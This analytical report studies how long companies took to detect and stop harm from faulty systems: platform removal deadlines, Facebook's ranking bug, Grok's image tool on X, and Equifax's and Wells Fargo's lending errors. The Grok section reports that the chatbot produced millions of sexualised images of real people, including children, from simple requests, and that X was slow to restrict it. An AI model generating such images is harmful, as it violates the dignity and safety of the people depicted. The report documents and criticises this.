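Much of the gap arises because the simulation's one-day delay is an average, while Schneider and Rizoiu's model leaves every post up for the full 24 hours. With that average, the simulated platform removes a third of illegal posts within ten hours, when removal does the most good. It also removes a post from every feed at once, including feeds it reached through reshares, whereas in Schneider and Rizoiu's model each copy lasts another day.

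The two studies disagree more about late removals. By Schneider and Rizoiu's formula, removing the climate posts after a week would still avoid 20% of the harm, whereas Goldstein and colleagues found that Facebook's removals after 30 hours prevented less than 1% of engagement. The studies count different things, since a post can stop attracting likes while its reshares continue to prompt new posts. But the 20% estimate also depends on Schneider and Rizoiu's assumption that replies keep arriving for a long time. Goldstein and colleagues observed how engagement with real posts declined, so their result seems the better guide to late removals, at least for American news pages.

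Users' reactions may reduce the benefit further. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) simulated an Italian debate about Covid vaccines to test the effect of banning the accounts that spread the most unreliable material. They estimated the effect both by deleting those accounts from the finished record and by banning them while the simulation was running. For the most effective methods of choosing whom to ban, the improvement was smaller when the bans happened during the simulation, because the remaining users' resharing made up for part of the loss. Estimates from a finished record are therefore best read as upper limits. The study covered account bans, so the effect may differ when a platform removes single posts.

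### What the law requires

Legal deadlines for removal differ in length and in the event that starts the clock.

| Law | Clock starts when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | The platform receives a removal order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| US Take It Down Act | The platform receives a valid request about an intimate image published without consent | 48 hours |
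| EU Digital Services Act | The platform learns of illegal content | "Expeditiously", with no number |
| Germany's NetzDG and Austria's KoPl-G, before the DSA | The platform receives a complaint | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise 7 days |

The one-hour rule has applied since June 2022. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, has required platforms to run a removal process since May 2026. The act also covers realistic fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

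Schneider and Rizoiu write that the DSA sets a limit of 24 hours, while Truong and colleagues say it replaced precise deadlines with broader requirements. The DSA text published by the Council of the European Union supports Truong and colleagues. Article 6 protects a platform from liability for illegal content if it acts "expeditiously" once it knows about the content. The 24-hour figure appears in recital 87, part of the explanatory introduction, as a benchmark for handling reports of hate speech, taken from a separate 2016 code of conduct. The same recital adds that other types of content may need longer or shorter timelines. Schneider and Rizoiu set out to assess both the code and the DSA, and probably confused the two. Their formula works for any delay, so the mistake does not affect it.

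All of these time limits start after someone has found the content. If the one-hour rule had existed in 2019 and an authority had sent an order the moment the Christchurch broadcast ended, Facebook could have left the video up until 77 minutes after the broadcast began and still met the deadline. The DSA forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on platforms to search for illegal posts, so it leaves much of the detection delay up to the platforms. It does try to speed up detection by giving priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with proven expertise in recognising illegal content.

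In Goldstein and colleagues' data, 93% of ordinary Facebook posts had received at least four-fifths of their engagement within two days. A platform that took the full 48 hours allowed to remove an image would therefore do little to limit the initial sharing, although removal would still make the image harder to find later.

### The cost of removing the wrong post

A shorter deadline leaves less time to judge whether a post is illegal. France's Constitutional Council struck down a removal deadline in the 2020 Loi Avia partly for this reason. According to Truong and colleagues, the council found that illegality is often not obvious, and that the deadline left no time to wait for a judge to rule. If a platform faces fines for missing deadlines but none for removing lawful posts, it has good reason to remove any post that might be illegal.

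Schneider and Rizoiu think large platforms have enough moderators for fast removal. They cite an estimate that each moderator handles 600 to 800 reports a day, which allows 36 to 48 seconds per report in an eight-hour day. That may be enough time to recognize a copy of a known video but not to assess a claim of defamation.

Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users in the EU appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a count by the blogger Maynard based on the platforms' own reports, found that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to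 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%.

Few users go on to appeal to an independent body, but those who do often win. The Commission reports that such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard finds that they did so in 85.5% of 7,770 decided disputes across all the largest platforms in the second half.

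These percentages are not error rates, because people appeal when they think they have a good case and nobody counts the wrongful removals that users accept. The totals also mix posts with suspended accounts and product listings. Since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, most of the reversals were probably unrelated to legal deadlines. The reports show that platforms reversed tens of millions of their decisions, but they don't link reversals to the speed of the original decision, so they can't show whether slower review would have prevented the mistakes.

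Because a post's half-life is short, a wrongful removal is hard to repair. If Facebook removes a lawful post an hour after it appears and restores it on appeal two days later, the post has missed the period in which it would have reached most of its audience.

### Slowing a post during the review

Goldstein and colleagues recommend investigating ways to slow the spread of posts, because removal comes too late. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms show a doubtful post to fewer people while they assess it, and immediately remove only obvious cases. This temporary limit leaves the post available to anyone who looks for it.

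Suppose a post's remaining engagement halves every 24 minutes and a review takes two hours. At full speed, the post receives 97% of its engagement before the reviewer decides. If the platform slows the post's spread to a quarter of that speed, it receives 58%. A harmful post then does about 40% less damage during the review, and a lawful one can still reach the rest of its audience afterwards if people are still interested in the subject.

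Wrongly slowing a post's spread does less harm than wrongly removing it, so a platform can slow a post on weaker evidence. Suppose that hiding a lawful post for two hours would do as much harm as leaving a harmful one up. The platform should then hide a post only if it is more likely than not to be harmful. If slowing a harmful post prevents 40% of its harm, and slowing a lawful post does a tenth as much harm as hiding it, the platform should slow any post with more than a 20% chance of being harmful. The advantage disappears when a delay harms the author as much as a removal would, as it might for a warning about a road closure or a call to a protest that afternoon.

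The largest platforms already limit the visibility of content more often than they remove it, according to Crowell & Moring. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reduced visibility can lower engagement while leaving the content available. In the paper's simulations, a program repeatedly compared conditions on a platform, such as the amount of harmful content and users' activity, with target levels. It then chose the mix of interventions predicted to bring conditions closest to the targets, with a penalty for interventions out of proportion to the offence. The program used severe interventions more selectively than the alternatives did, and the platform recovered better from sudden surges of harmful posts.

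Users may not notice that a platform has slowed the spread of their posts, which makes mistakes harder to correct. The DSA therefore treats demoting a post much like removing it. The platform must tell the user what it did, why, and how to contest the decision, unless the content is deceptive commercial material spread in bulk, for example through fake accounts.

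## Faults in a platform's own systems: Facebook's ranking error and Grok's image tool

Sometimes the platform's own software causes the harm, and one repair can stop it for every user at once. Facebook took more than four months to repair a fault in its News Feed because its engineers couldn't find the cause. When Grok, the chatbot on X, began undressing people in photos, the responsible function was obvious, but X still took about eleven days to restrict it, and even then only partly.

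### Facebook's News Feed, October 2021 to March 2022

Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* explains that Facebook's ranking software is supposed to demote posts that fact-checkers have debunked, along with other "borderline" content. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, which draws on an internal Facebook report, says that the software was instead distributing such posts more widely, increasing views by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

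The detection-to-intervention latency was therefore between 131 and 161 days, depending on when in October the engineers noticed the fault. The six-month duration given in press reports seems to run to 31 March, when the story became public.

The detection delay is much less certain. According to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), the bug dated from 2019. If it was already raising views then, detection took at least 21 months. But it may have had no noticeable effect until October 2021, much as Power Peg sat unused at Knight Capital for years. In that case, Facebook's engineers could have caught the bug within days.

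With a 30% rise, a debunked post that would normally have had 1,000 views had 1,300. Even if the rise had stayed at its peak until the repair, the fault would have added only as many views as these posts normally get in 39 to 48 days. According to the internal report, as much as half of all News Feed views were also exposed to potential "integrity risks", though this doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

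Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed that there had been a bug and that it had fixed it, but disputed how serious the bug was. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes Meta spokesman Joe Osborne as saying that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, which had "no meaningful, long-term impact on problematic content". His statement does not rule out large temporary rises in views, and Facebook's own employees had called the episode a "massive ranking failure". It did not include daily view counts for the demoted posts, which would settle the matter.

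### Limiting the harm without knowing the cause

*‘Massive ranking failure’ meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation* (Smith, 2022) reports that the engineers treated the case as a high priority, so neglect is not a good explanation for the delay. Meta said only that it had traced the problem to "a software bug". The bug's age probably made it harder to find, since engineers reviewing that autumn's changes would not have come across it. The surge also came and went, which may have hidden the cause, because misinformation can rise with events in the news and a fall can look like a successful repair.

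Repairs to an intermittent fault are also hard to verify. If a surge tends to return after three weeks, two weeks without one is little evidence that the repair worked.

Returning to an earlier version would probably not have worked. A version from September 2021 would still have contained the 2019 bug, and reverting to one from before the bug would have undone about two years of other changes. A later change may have triggered the bug. Reversing that change would then have been enough, but the engineers would have had to identify it first. Facebook could also have shown posts chronologically, which would have removed the faulty ranking but also the demotion of debunked posts.

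A temporary limit looks more promising. Fact-checkers had already reviewed many of the posts, so Facebook could have capped how many people each debunked post could reach, using a separate rule applied after the ranking. Facebook would not have needed to diagnose the fault first, and an unnecessary cap would have done little harm because Facebook meant to demote these posts anyway. The cap would have failed if the fault lay in the fact-checkers' ratings or in how the software read them. It would also have missed the nudity and violence that Smith says the system failed to moderate, unless Facebook had reliable labels for those posts.

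The headline of Carpenter (2022), *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, blames the company's size. Size may well have made the bug harder to find, but a cap on debunked posts would not have required anyone to find it.

### Grok's image tool, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI also owns. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask the account to alter it, and the account would post the result publicly.

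The first public warning came months before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 article from the news site 404 Media about Grok publicly removing clothes from images of women on X. In August, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content. Requests to undress people then escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics.

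Most of the dates below come from the brief. The date of the new editing feature comes from The Independent, and the date when Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, first contacted X comes from Ofcom (2026).

| Date | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 404 Media reports that Grok removes women's clothes in public posts | Early sign |
| 28 December | Grok's account posts an apology for sexualised images of two young girls | Detection |
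| 29 December | X presents users with a feature for altering real photos | Harm speeds up |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge | Harm speeds up |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation | Outside pressure |
| 3 January | X warns users against making illegal images but announces no change to Grok | Decision |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | Outside pressure |
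| 8–9 January | X limits image requests to the public account to paying users | First restriction |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | Outside pressure |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Second restriction |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Outside pressure |

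Software generates Grok's posts, so the apology of 28 December doesn't prove that anyone at xAI knew of the problem. Neither does a later post claiming that "we" were "urgently fixing" lapses in safeguards, which *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January. Three days later, a user could still get an image by asking Grok to put a woman in a transparent bikini (Fortune, 2026).

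X certainly knew about the illegal images by 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the company's first official response blamed users for the images and threatened to suspend their accounts. From then on, the delay was in deciding to switch the function off, which did not require finding a bug first.

### Counting the images

Researchers made several estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted. The two largest came from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group.

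Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. The totals came from an analytics company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised.

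CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised.

| Estimate by | Period | What it counts | Sexualised images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December – 8 January | Women only | at least 200,000 |
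| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Women, men and children | about 273,000 |
| Genevieve Oh, independent researcher | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | about 161,000 |
| Copyleaks, AI detection company | 31 December | Non-consensual images in the stream it observed | about 1,440 |

Oh's figure comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), which reports 6,700 images an hour. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives the same number for the whole 24 hours, probably by mistake, since that would make Oh's count 24 times lower than Bloomberg's. Indicator also reports Copyleaks' estimate of roughly one image a minute. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative, and it covers only the images the company observed, so it isn't a total for X.

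Most of the gap between the two large estimates comes from definitions. CCDH counted men and children, and treated a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Its overall figure has little sampling error because it used a random sample of 20,000. The error is proportionally larger for children, since CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated from them that there were more than 23,000 across X. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

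Neither count shows how many of the people pictured had consented. Dazed notes that some creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, asked Grok to edit their own pictures. Musk previously sued CCDH over its collection of data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The newspaper's separate analysis makes it hard to dismiss the scale as a hostile group's invention.

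### What eleven days added

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after X let only paying users request them, so this was the first restriction with a clear effect. They date the restriction to 8 January, while others give 9 January, perhaps because of time zones. The next table counts whole days up to the end of 8 January and assumes that Grok posted images at a steady rate.

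| Counting from | Days | At the newspaper's rate | At CCDH's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December, the day after Grok's apology | 11 | at least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |
| 2 January, when France opened its investigation | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.9 million |
| 5 January, when Ofcom contacted X | 4 | 0.8 million | 1.1 million |

The newspaper's figure in the first row covers only nine of the eleven days. Even on the shortest count, Grok posted about 800,000 sexualised images of women after a national regulator asked X for an explanation. Each further hour added 8,000 to 11,000 images.

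Stopping the tool also did not remove the images it had already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. If the sample was representative, nearly 7,000 such images remained. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct web address.

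### X's reasons for partial restrictions

The limit of 8–9 January applied to requests to Grok's public account. *Elon Musk's X Partially Restricts Grok's Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy* (2026) reports that Grok's editing tools remained open to all X users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the standalone Grok app still generated images for free.

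X argued that limiting the tool to paying users would stop anonymous users from abusing it, according to the German broadcaster DW. People who pay are easier to trace, so some may have behaved better, but punishing a user afterwards does not stop the image from appearing. AI Forensics also found that verified users had made 22% of Grok's images before the limit. If they had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, Grok would still have posted 44,000 to 60,000 sexualised images a day. The true number could be lower, because the 22% covers images of every kind and verified users may have made a smaller share of the sexualised ones.

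Another defence, in a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), was that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" might occasionally cause something unexpected, which the company would fix immediately. AI Forensics found that Grok responded to simple requests, without any tricks. Grok went on doing so for days after X had acknowledged the problem.

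On 14 January X went further, saying it had stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users in places where such images are illegal from generating them through either the account or the chatbot inside X. A block by location works only if the company has read each country's law correctly and built the block properly. Taylor Wessing notes that on the morning after the announcement, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear.

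The restrictions largely worked on the public account. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January, and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. If the total number of images also fell to the 22% that verified users had been making, the number showing people in minimal attire fell to about 4% of its earlier level. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

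Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private. After X announced its new curbs, nine journalists tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it sometimes produced such images even after they had warned it that the person did not consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. Closing the public route slowed the harm because a picture made in private reaches fewer people at first than one posted under the victim's own photo, though anyone can publish the private picture later.

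### What a full suspension would have cost

X could have stopped the public account from making any images until it had a working filter. Users would also have lost harmless pictures, about 289,000 a day by the newspaper's estimate and 145,000 by CCDH's, or between 0.5 and 1.5 for every sexualised picture prevented. If only one in ten of the sexualised pictures lacked consent, users would have lost 5 to 14 harmless pictures for each non-consensual one prevented. Even then, suspension seems clearly justified, because people who wanted harmless pictures could have waited a week or used another program.

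X had more to lose from suspension than those users did. On 6 January, its head of product announced that the platform had just had the highest engagement in its history. He didn't mention the images, and his post doesn't show how much of the traffic they brought in. Still, by waiting, X avoided losses of its own while the harm to the women and children in the pictures continued.

Withdrawing only the 29 December editing feature would have been a weaker step. It might have slowed the harm a great deal, since Grok posted about 35,000 images a day before Musk's posts, but users had been able to ask the account to undress people since at least May.

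Malaysia and Indonesia suspended the whole service, although a national block protects people only from users inside the country. *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, says that some bans were later lifted because of safety measures.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom opened its formal case a week after it first contacted X, and by then X had already introduced the paid limit. The regulator can't switch off a feature by its own order. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to require internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it. The court can grant such an order on an interim basis.

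On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). AI Forensics describes a similar legal gap in the EU, where the Digital Services Act covers Grok inside X but not Grok's own website and apps. In both places, regulators had the most power over the public account, where X's restrictions were also tightest.

Later in February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. This is a much better check on a repair than the company's own announcement.

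Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding nine months after it opened the case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X. X changed its settings after Ofcom raised this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom plans another update later in 2026.

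### When diagnosis matters

Facebook's latency was more than ten times as long as X's if X's is measured from 28 December. That comparison makes X's response look better than it was, because its engineers had nothing to diagnose. Measured from the 404 Media article, X took more than seven months to impose its first restriction, longer than Facebook took to repair a bug that it initially couldn't find.

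Better tools for tracing faults could have shortened the delay at Facebook. They would not have helped at X, because the company needed a rule, agreed in advance, for when to switch the image tool off. If one sexualised picture of a real child had been enough to trigger that rule, staff would have suspended the tool by 28 December, before the surge began.

Outsiders could also check X's claims in ways they couldn't check Facebook's. Grok posted its images publicly, so researchers could count them within days and test each restriction as X announced it. The extra views on Facebook were visible only in the company's own data, and the public learned of the fault from an internal report almost three weeks after the repair.

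## Credit: Equifax's wrong scores and Wells Fargo's wrong denials

Wrong credit scores are harder for outsiders to detect than the pictures Grok posted, which anyone could look at. Someone with a wrong score sees only a refusal or a higher interest rate, and has no correct score for comparison. A fault in lending software can therefore continue until the company that runs the software finds it. Equifax, which sells credit scores to lenders, took about three weeks to fix a fault in 2022. Wells Fargo took eight years to fix one that wrongly denied homeowners help with their mortgages.

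### Three weeks of wrong scores

Equifax is one of the three major US credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculates scores from those records. After the change, some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to a *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. Equifax settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

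Many of the inputs to a credit score depend on the date, such as the number of times a person has applied for credit in the past month. If the date had stuck at 1 January, for example, someone scored on 30 March would have got the count for December. The underlying credit records stayed correct.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Equifax puts the faulty code into use | Onset |
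| 22 March | Equifax opens an investigation | Detection, at the latest |
| 6 April | Equifax partly repairs the fault | Partial stop |
| 8 April | Equifax completes the repair | Full stop |
| About 19 May | Lenders learn of the fault | Notice |
| 2 August | Equifax publishes a statement after a newspaper report | Public disclosure |

The dates of the investigation and repair come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax. It doesn't identify who raised the alarm, so the first usable signal may have come before 22 March. The detection delay was therefore at most five days, and the detection-to-intervention latency was at least 17. Public accounts don't explain why intervention took that long. Rolling back the previous week's change was an obvious option, but Equifax (2022) described the server as a legacy system awaiting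 replacement, and old systems can be hard to change safely.

The same statement dated the repair to 6 April, but Pennsylvania dates it to 8 April. Equifax now uses the later date, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

Only Equifax could repair the code, but lenders could have stopped relying on its scores if they had known about the fault. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported on 27 May that lenders had first heard about a week earlier. *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), a notice to customers from the reseller SharperLending, is dated 19 May. Equifax's chief executive told investors in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, which would put the first contacts between late April and late May.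 The repair was complete before any of these dates, so lenders could use the notice to reopen old decisions but not to avoid bad ones.

Equifax did not issue a public statement until 2 August, 116 days after the repair. Fortune (2022) reports that the statement came after The Wall Street Journal had published a story about the wrong scores.

### How many scores moved

Published counts range from 139,000 people to about four million because they measure different things. The largest comes from a class action against Equifax. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes in the class everyone for whom Equifax reported a changed score or attribute (a fact used to calculate a score), however small the difference.

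| People | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 million | Any change in a score or attribute | *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* |
| Over 600,000 | Score fell by 10 points or more | CFPB |
| Fewer than 300,000 | Score moved by 25 points or more, up or down | Equifax |
| 139,000 | Score fell by 25 points or more | CFPB |

All four counts are based on Equifax's own analysis in 2022, when the company recalculated scores with the corrected code and compared them with the scores it had sold. The analysis may have missed people, since the Pennsylvania Attorney General notes that Equifax's figure for that state left out an unknown number of "soft" inquiries, which don't appear on a person's credit report.

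If the two 25-point counts cover the same population, up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high. Some may have taken out loans they would struggle to repay, and their lenders charged too little for the risk.

Equifax initially said that only a "small number" of people may have received a different credit decision, while the CFPB found that thousands may have been offered worse terms. The number depends on how lenders use scores. If a lender sets prices by 20-point score bands, a 25-point drop always moves an applicant into a more expensive band, and a 10-point drop does so about half the time. A lender with a single cut-off would treat most of these applicants the same as before.

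If Equifax had warned lenders on 22 March, many could have bought scores elsewhere. Assuming the drops in scores occurred at a steady rate, about 107,000 of the 139,000 largest came after that date.

Equifax might have prevented all of these errors by comparing the old and new code on a small random sample of files. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that Equifax told Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, that about 12% of scores may have been wrong. At that rate, the chance of finding no difference in 50 randomly chosen files would have been 0.88 to the power of 50, or about one in 600. The Pennsylvania settlement now requires Equifax to review the testing of such changes before release, but it sets no deadline for stopping a fault that gets through.

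### Why the repair did not reach past loans

The corrected code produced correct scores for new applications, but it did not change the decisions lenders had already made using the wrong scores. Equifax could not reopen those decisions, and the lender might have sold the loan by then.

A borrower with a mispriced loan keeps overpaying after the software is fixed. Suppose a wrong score raised the rate on a $300,000, 30-year mortgage from 5% to 5.25%. The borrower would pay about $46 more each month and nearly $17,000 more over the full term. Exposure time measures only how long the faulty system kept making decisions, so it leaves out the years of overpayment that follow.

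Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that corrected their customers' terms. In an August 2022 letter to companies that resell its data to mortgage lenders, Equifax (2022) asked each claimant for its own assessment of the damage and its progress in putting things right with consumers. A borrower's relief therefore depended on the lender choosing to review its old loans. In 2024 the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* reported that "dozens" of lenders and insurers had done so. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* also reports "dozens", citing a later settlement with New York.

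Rejected applicants were harder to help because they had no loan to adjust. They might have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house they wanted. Equifax advised people who thought the fault had affected them to contact their lender, but in May 2022 it was not notifying consumers, so few would have had a reason to call. In its order, the CFPB counted this against Equifax, finding that consumers could not avoid the errors or "the method and speed with which the company responded to them".

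Another Equifax fault from the same month shows how long it can take to clean up stored records. A coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax repaired the code on 12 April 2022 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup it found 10,000 older duplicates, some dating back to January 2020.

People have yet to receive compensation for the wrong scores. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a federal court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, more than four years after the repair. Equifax denies liability. Before legal fees, each person would get $25 if all four million claimed, or $250 if one in ten did. Lawyers for the class say that everyone with a valid claim will be treated the same, so a person refused a mortgage might get no more than someone whose score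 moved by a point.

### Wells Fargo, 2010 to 2018

A mortgage modification changes the terms of a home loan so that a borrower who has fallen behind can afford it. Wells Fargo used software to determine who qualified. According to HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*, the software miscalculated foreclosure attorneys' fees, which affected borrowers' eligibility. It set the fees too high, and the bank denied modifications to borrowers who should have received them (Fortune, 2018).

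Wells Fargo disclosed the error in a company filing in August 2018 and raised its estimates three months later.

| | August 2018 filing | November 2018 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure cases affected | April 2010 – October 2015 | 15 March 2010 – 30 April 2018 |
| Customers wrongly denied or not offered help | about 625 | about 870 |
| Of those, customers who lost their homes | about 400 | about 545 |

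The figures grew because the first repair was incomplete. WFAE (2018) reports that the bank corrected one error on 2 October 2015 (HousingWire gives 20 October) and a wider internal review later found a related one. New controls took effect on 30 April 2018, so part of the fault lasted two and a half years after the first repair. If the bank had checked in 2015 whether it was now approving qualified borrowers, it might have found the rest of the fault.

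The date of the first signal isn't known, so nobody can divide the eight years exactly into detection delay and latency. But at least some of it was latency by the CFPB's account. The CFPB said when it announced a wider order against Wells Fargo in December 2022 that the bank had improperly denied thousands of modifications and had known of the problem for years before dealing with it. That count is much larger than 870 and may include other errors.

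Wells Fargo maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). The bank has a point, because some of these borrowers would have defaulted again even on easier terms. The 545 foreclosures are therefore homes lost after a wrongful denial, but not necessarily because of it. But because the bank wrongly denied these families, nobody can now tell which of them would have kept up their payments.

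The bank apologised and assigned each customer a single contact person, according to National Mortgage News. American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes* reports that the bank initially reserved $8 million, an average of $12,800 for each of the 625 customers known at the time.

### Two wrongful denials a week

The 870 wrongful denials over eight years average about 107 a year, or two a week. Slightly more than one foreclosure a week followed. An incident team that ranks faults by the number of people affected each day would put this one near the bottom.

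A monitor that tracked only the overall refusal rate would probably have missed the fault too. Suppose the bank handled 20,000 requests a year and normally refused 40% of them. The fault would have raised the rate to about 40.5%. With one false alarm per million decisions, the formula for the quickest possible detection gives about 265,000 decisions, or 13 years of requests. The bank introduced its new controls before the monitor would have detected the fault.

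Checking the calculation itself would have been far quicker. The bank knew, or could find out, what its lawyers charged for a foreclosure, and a clerk who compared a few dozen of the tool's estimates with real invoices might well have noticed that the estimates were too high. Borrowers could not make this comparison because the bank never charged them the miscalculated fees.

Unlike a wrongful trade, a wrongful denial can also often be reversed for a while. The bank can still offer the modification until it forecloses and the house is sold. Until then, it has a second chance to catch each mistake, even if it doesn't yet know that the tool is faulty.

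Staff could use that chance by recalculating every refusal before a foreclosure went ahead. At the invented volumes above, they would check 8,000 files a year. At half an hour per file, the work would occupy about two full-time employees and take about 60 hours for each home lost under the faulty tool. That is a small effort even if only half of those homes could have been saved. The check works only if staff calculate the fees independently, because copying the tool's figure would repeat the mistake.

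### Why repayments reveal faults late

The natural way to test a lending model is to see whether the people it approves repay, which takes months. If a lender counts a loan as a default once a payment is 90 days late, a borrower who takes out a loan in January and misses the first payment in February will not be recorded as a default until May. Most people who default make some payments first, so a lender may wait a year or more before it can judge January's decisions.

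Lenders never see whether refused applicants would have repaid. A fault that approves too many risky borrowers eventually shows up as losses, but default figures can improve when a fault refuses too many good ones.

Suppose a lender would normally approve 700 safe borrowers with a 3% chance of default and 100 acceptable borrowers with a 6% chance. It expects 27 defaults among the 800 loans, a rate of 3.4%. Then a fault makes its model refuse the 100 acceptable borrowers. Now the lender expects 21 defaults among 700 loans, a rate of 3.0%. Managers who watched only this rate would think the model had improved, although it had refused 94 people who would have repaid.

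The lender can recover some of the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of the people its model would refuse. This costs money, since more of them will default, and those who do may end up worse off than if the lender had turned them away. The results still take months. Having staff review a sample of refusals is faster and would catch a wrong date or an inflated fee, but it can't show who would have repaid.

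### The population stability index

Lenders therefore also monitor the scores themselves, which are available immediately. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the spread of scores among current applicants has moved from the spread in a baseline period, such as the months in which the lender built the model. The lender sorts scores into bands. If e is a band's share of applicants in the baseline and a is its share now, the band adds

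(a − e) × ln(a / e)

to the index. The total is zero when every share matches the baseline, and it grows as the shares move apart.

| Score band | Baseline share | Share this month | Added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

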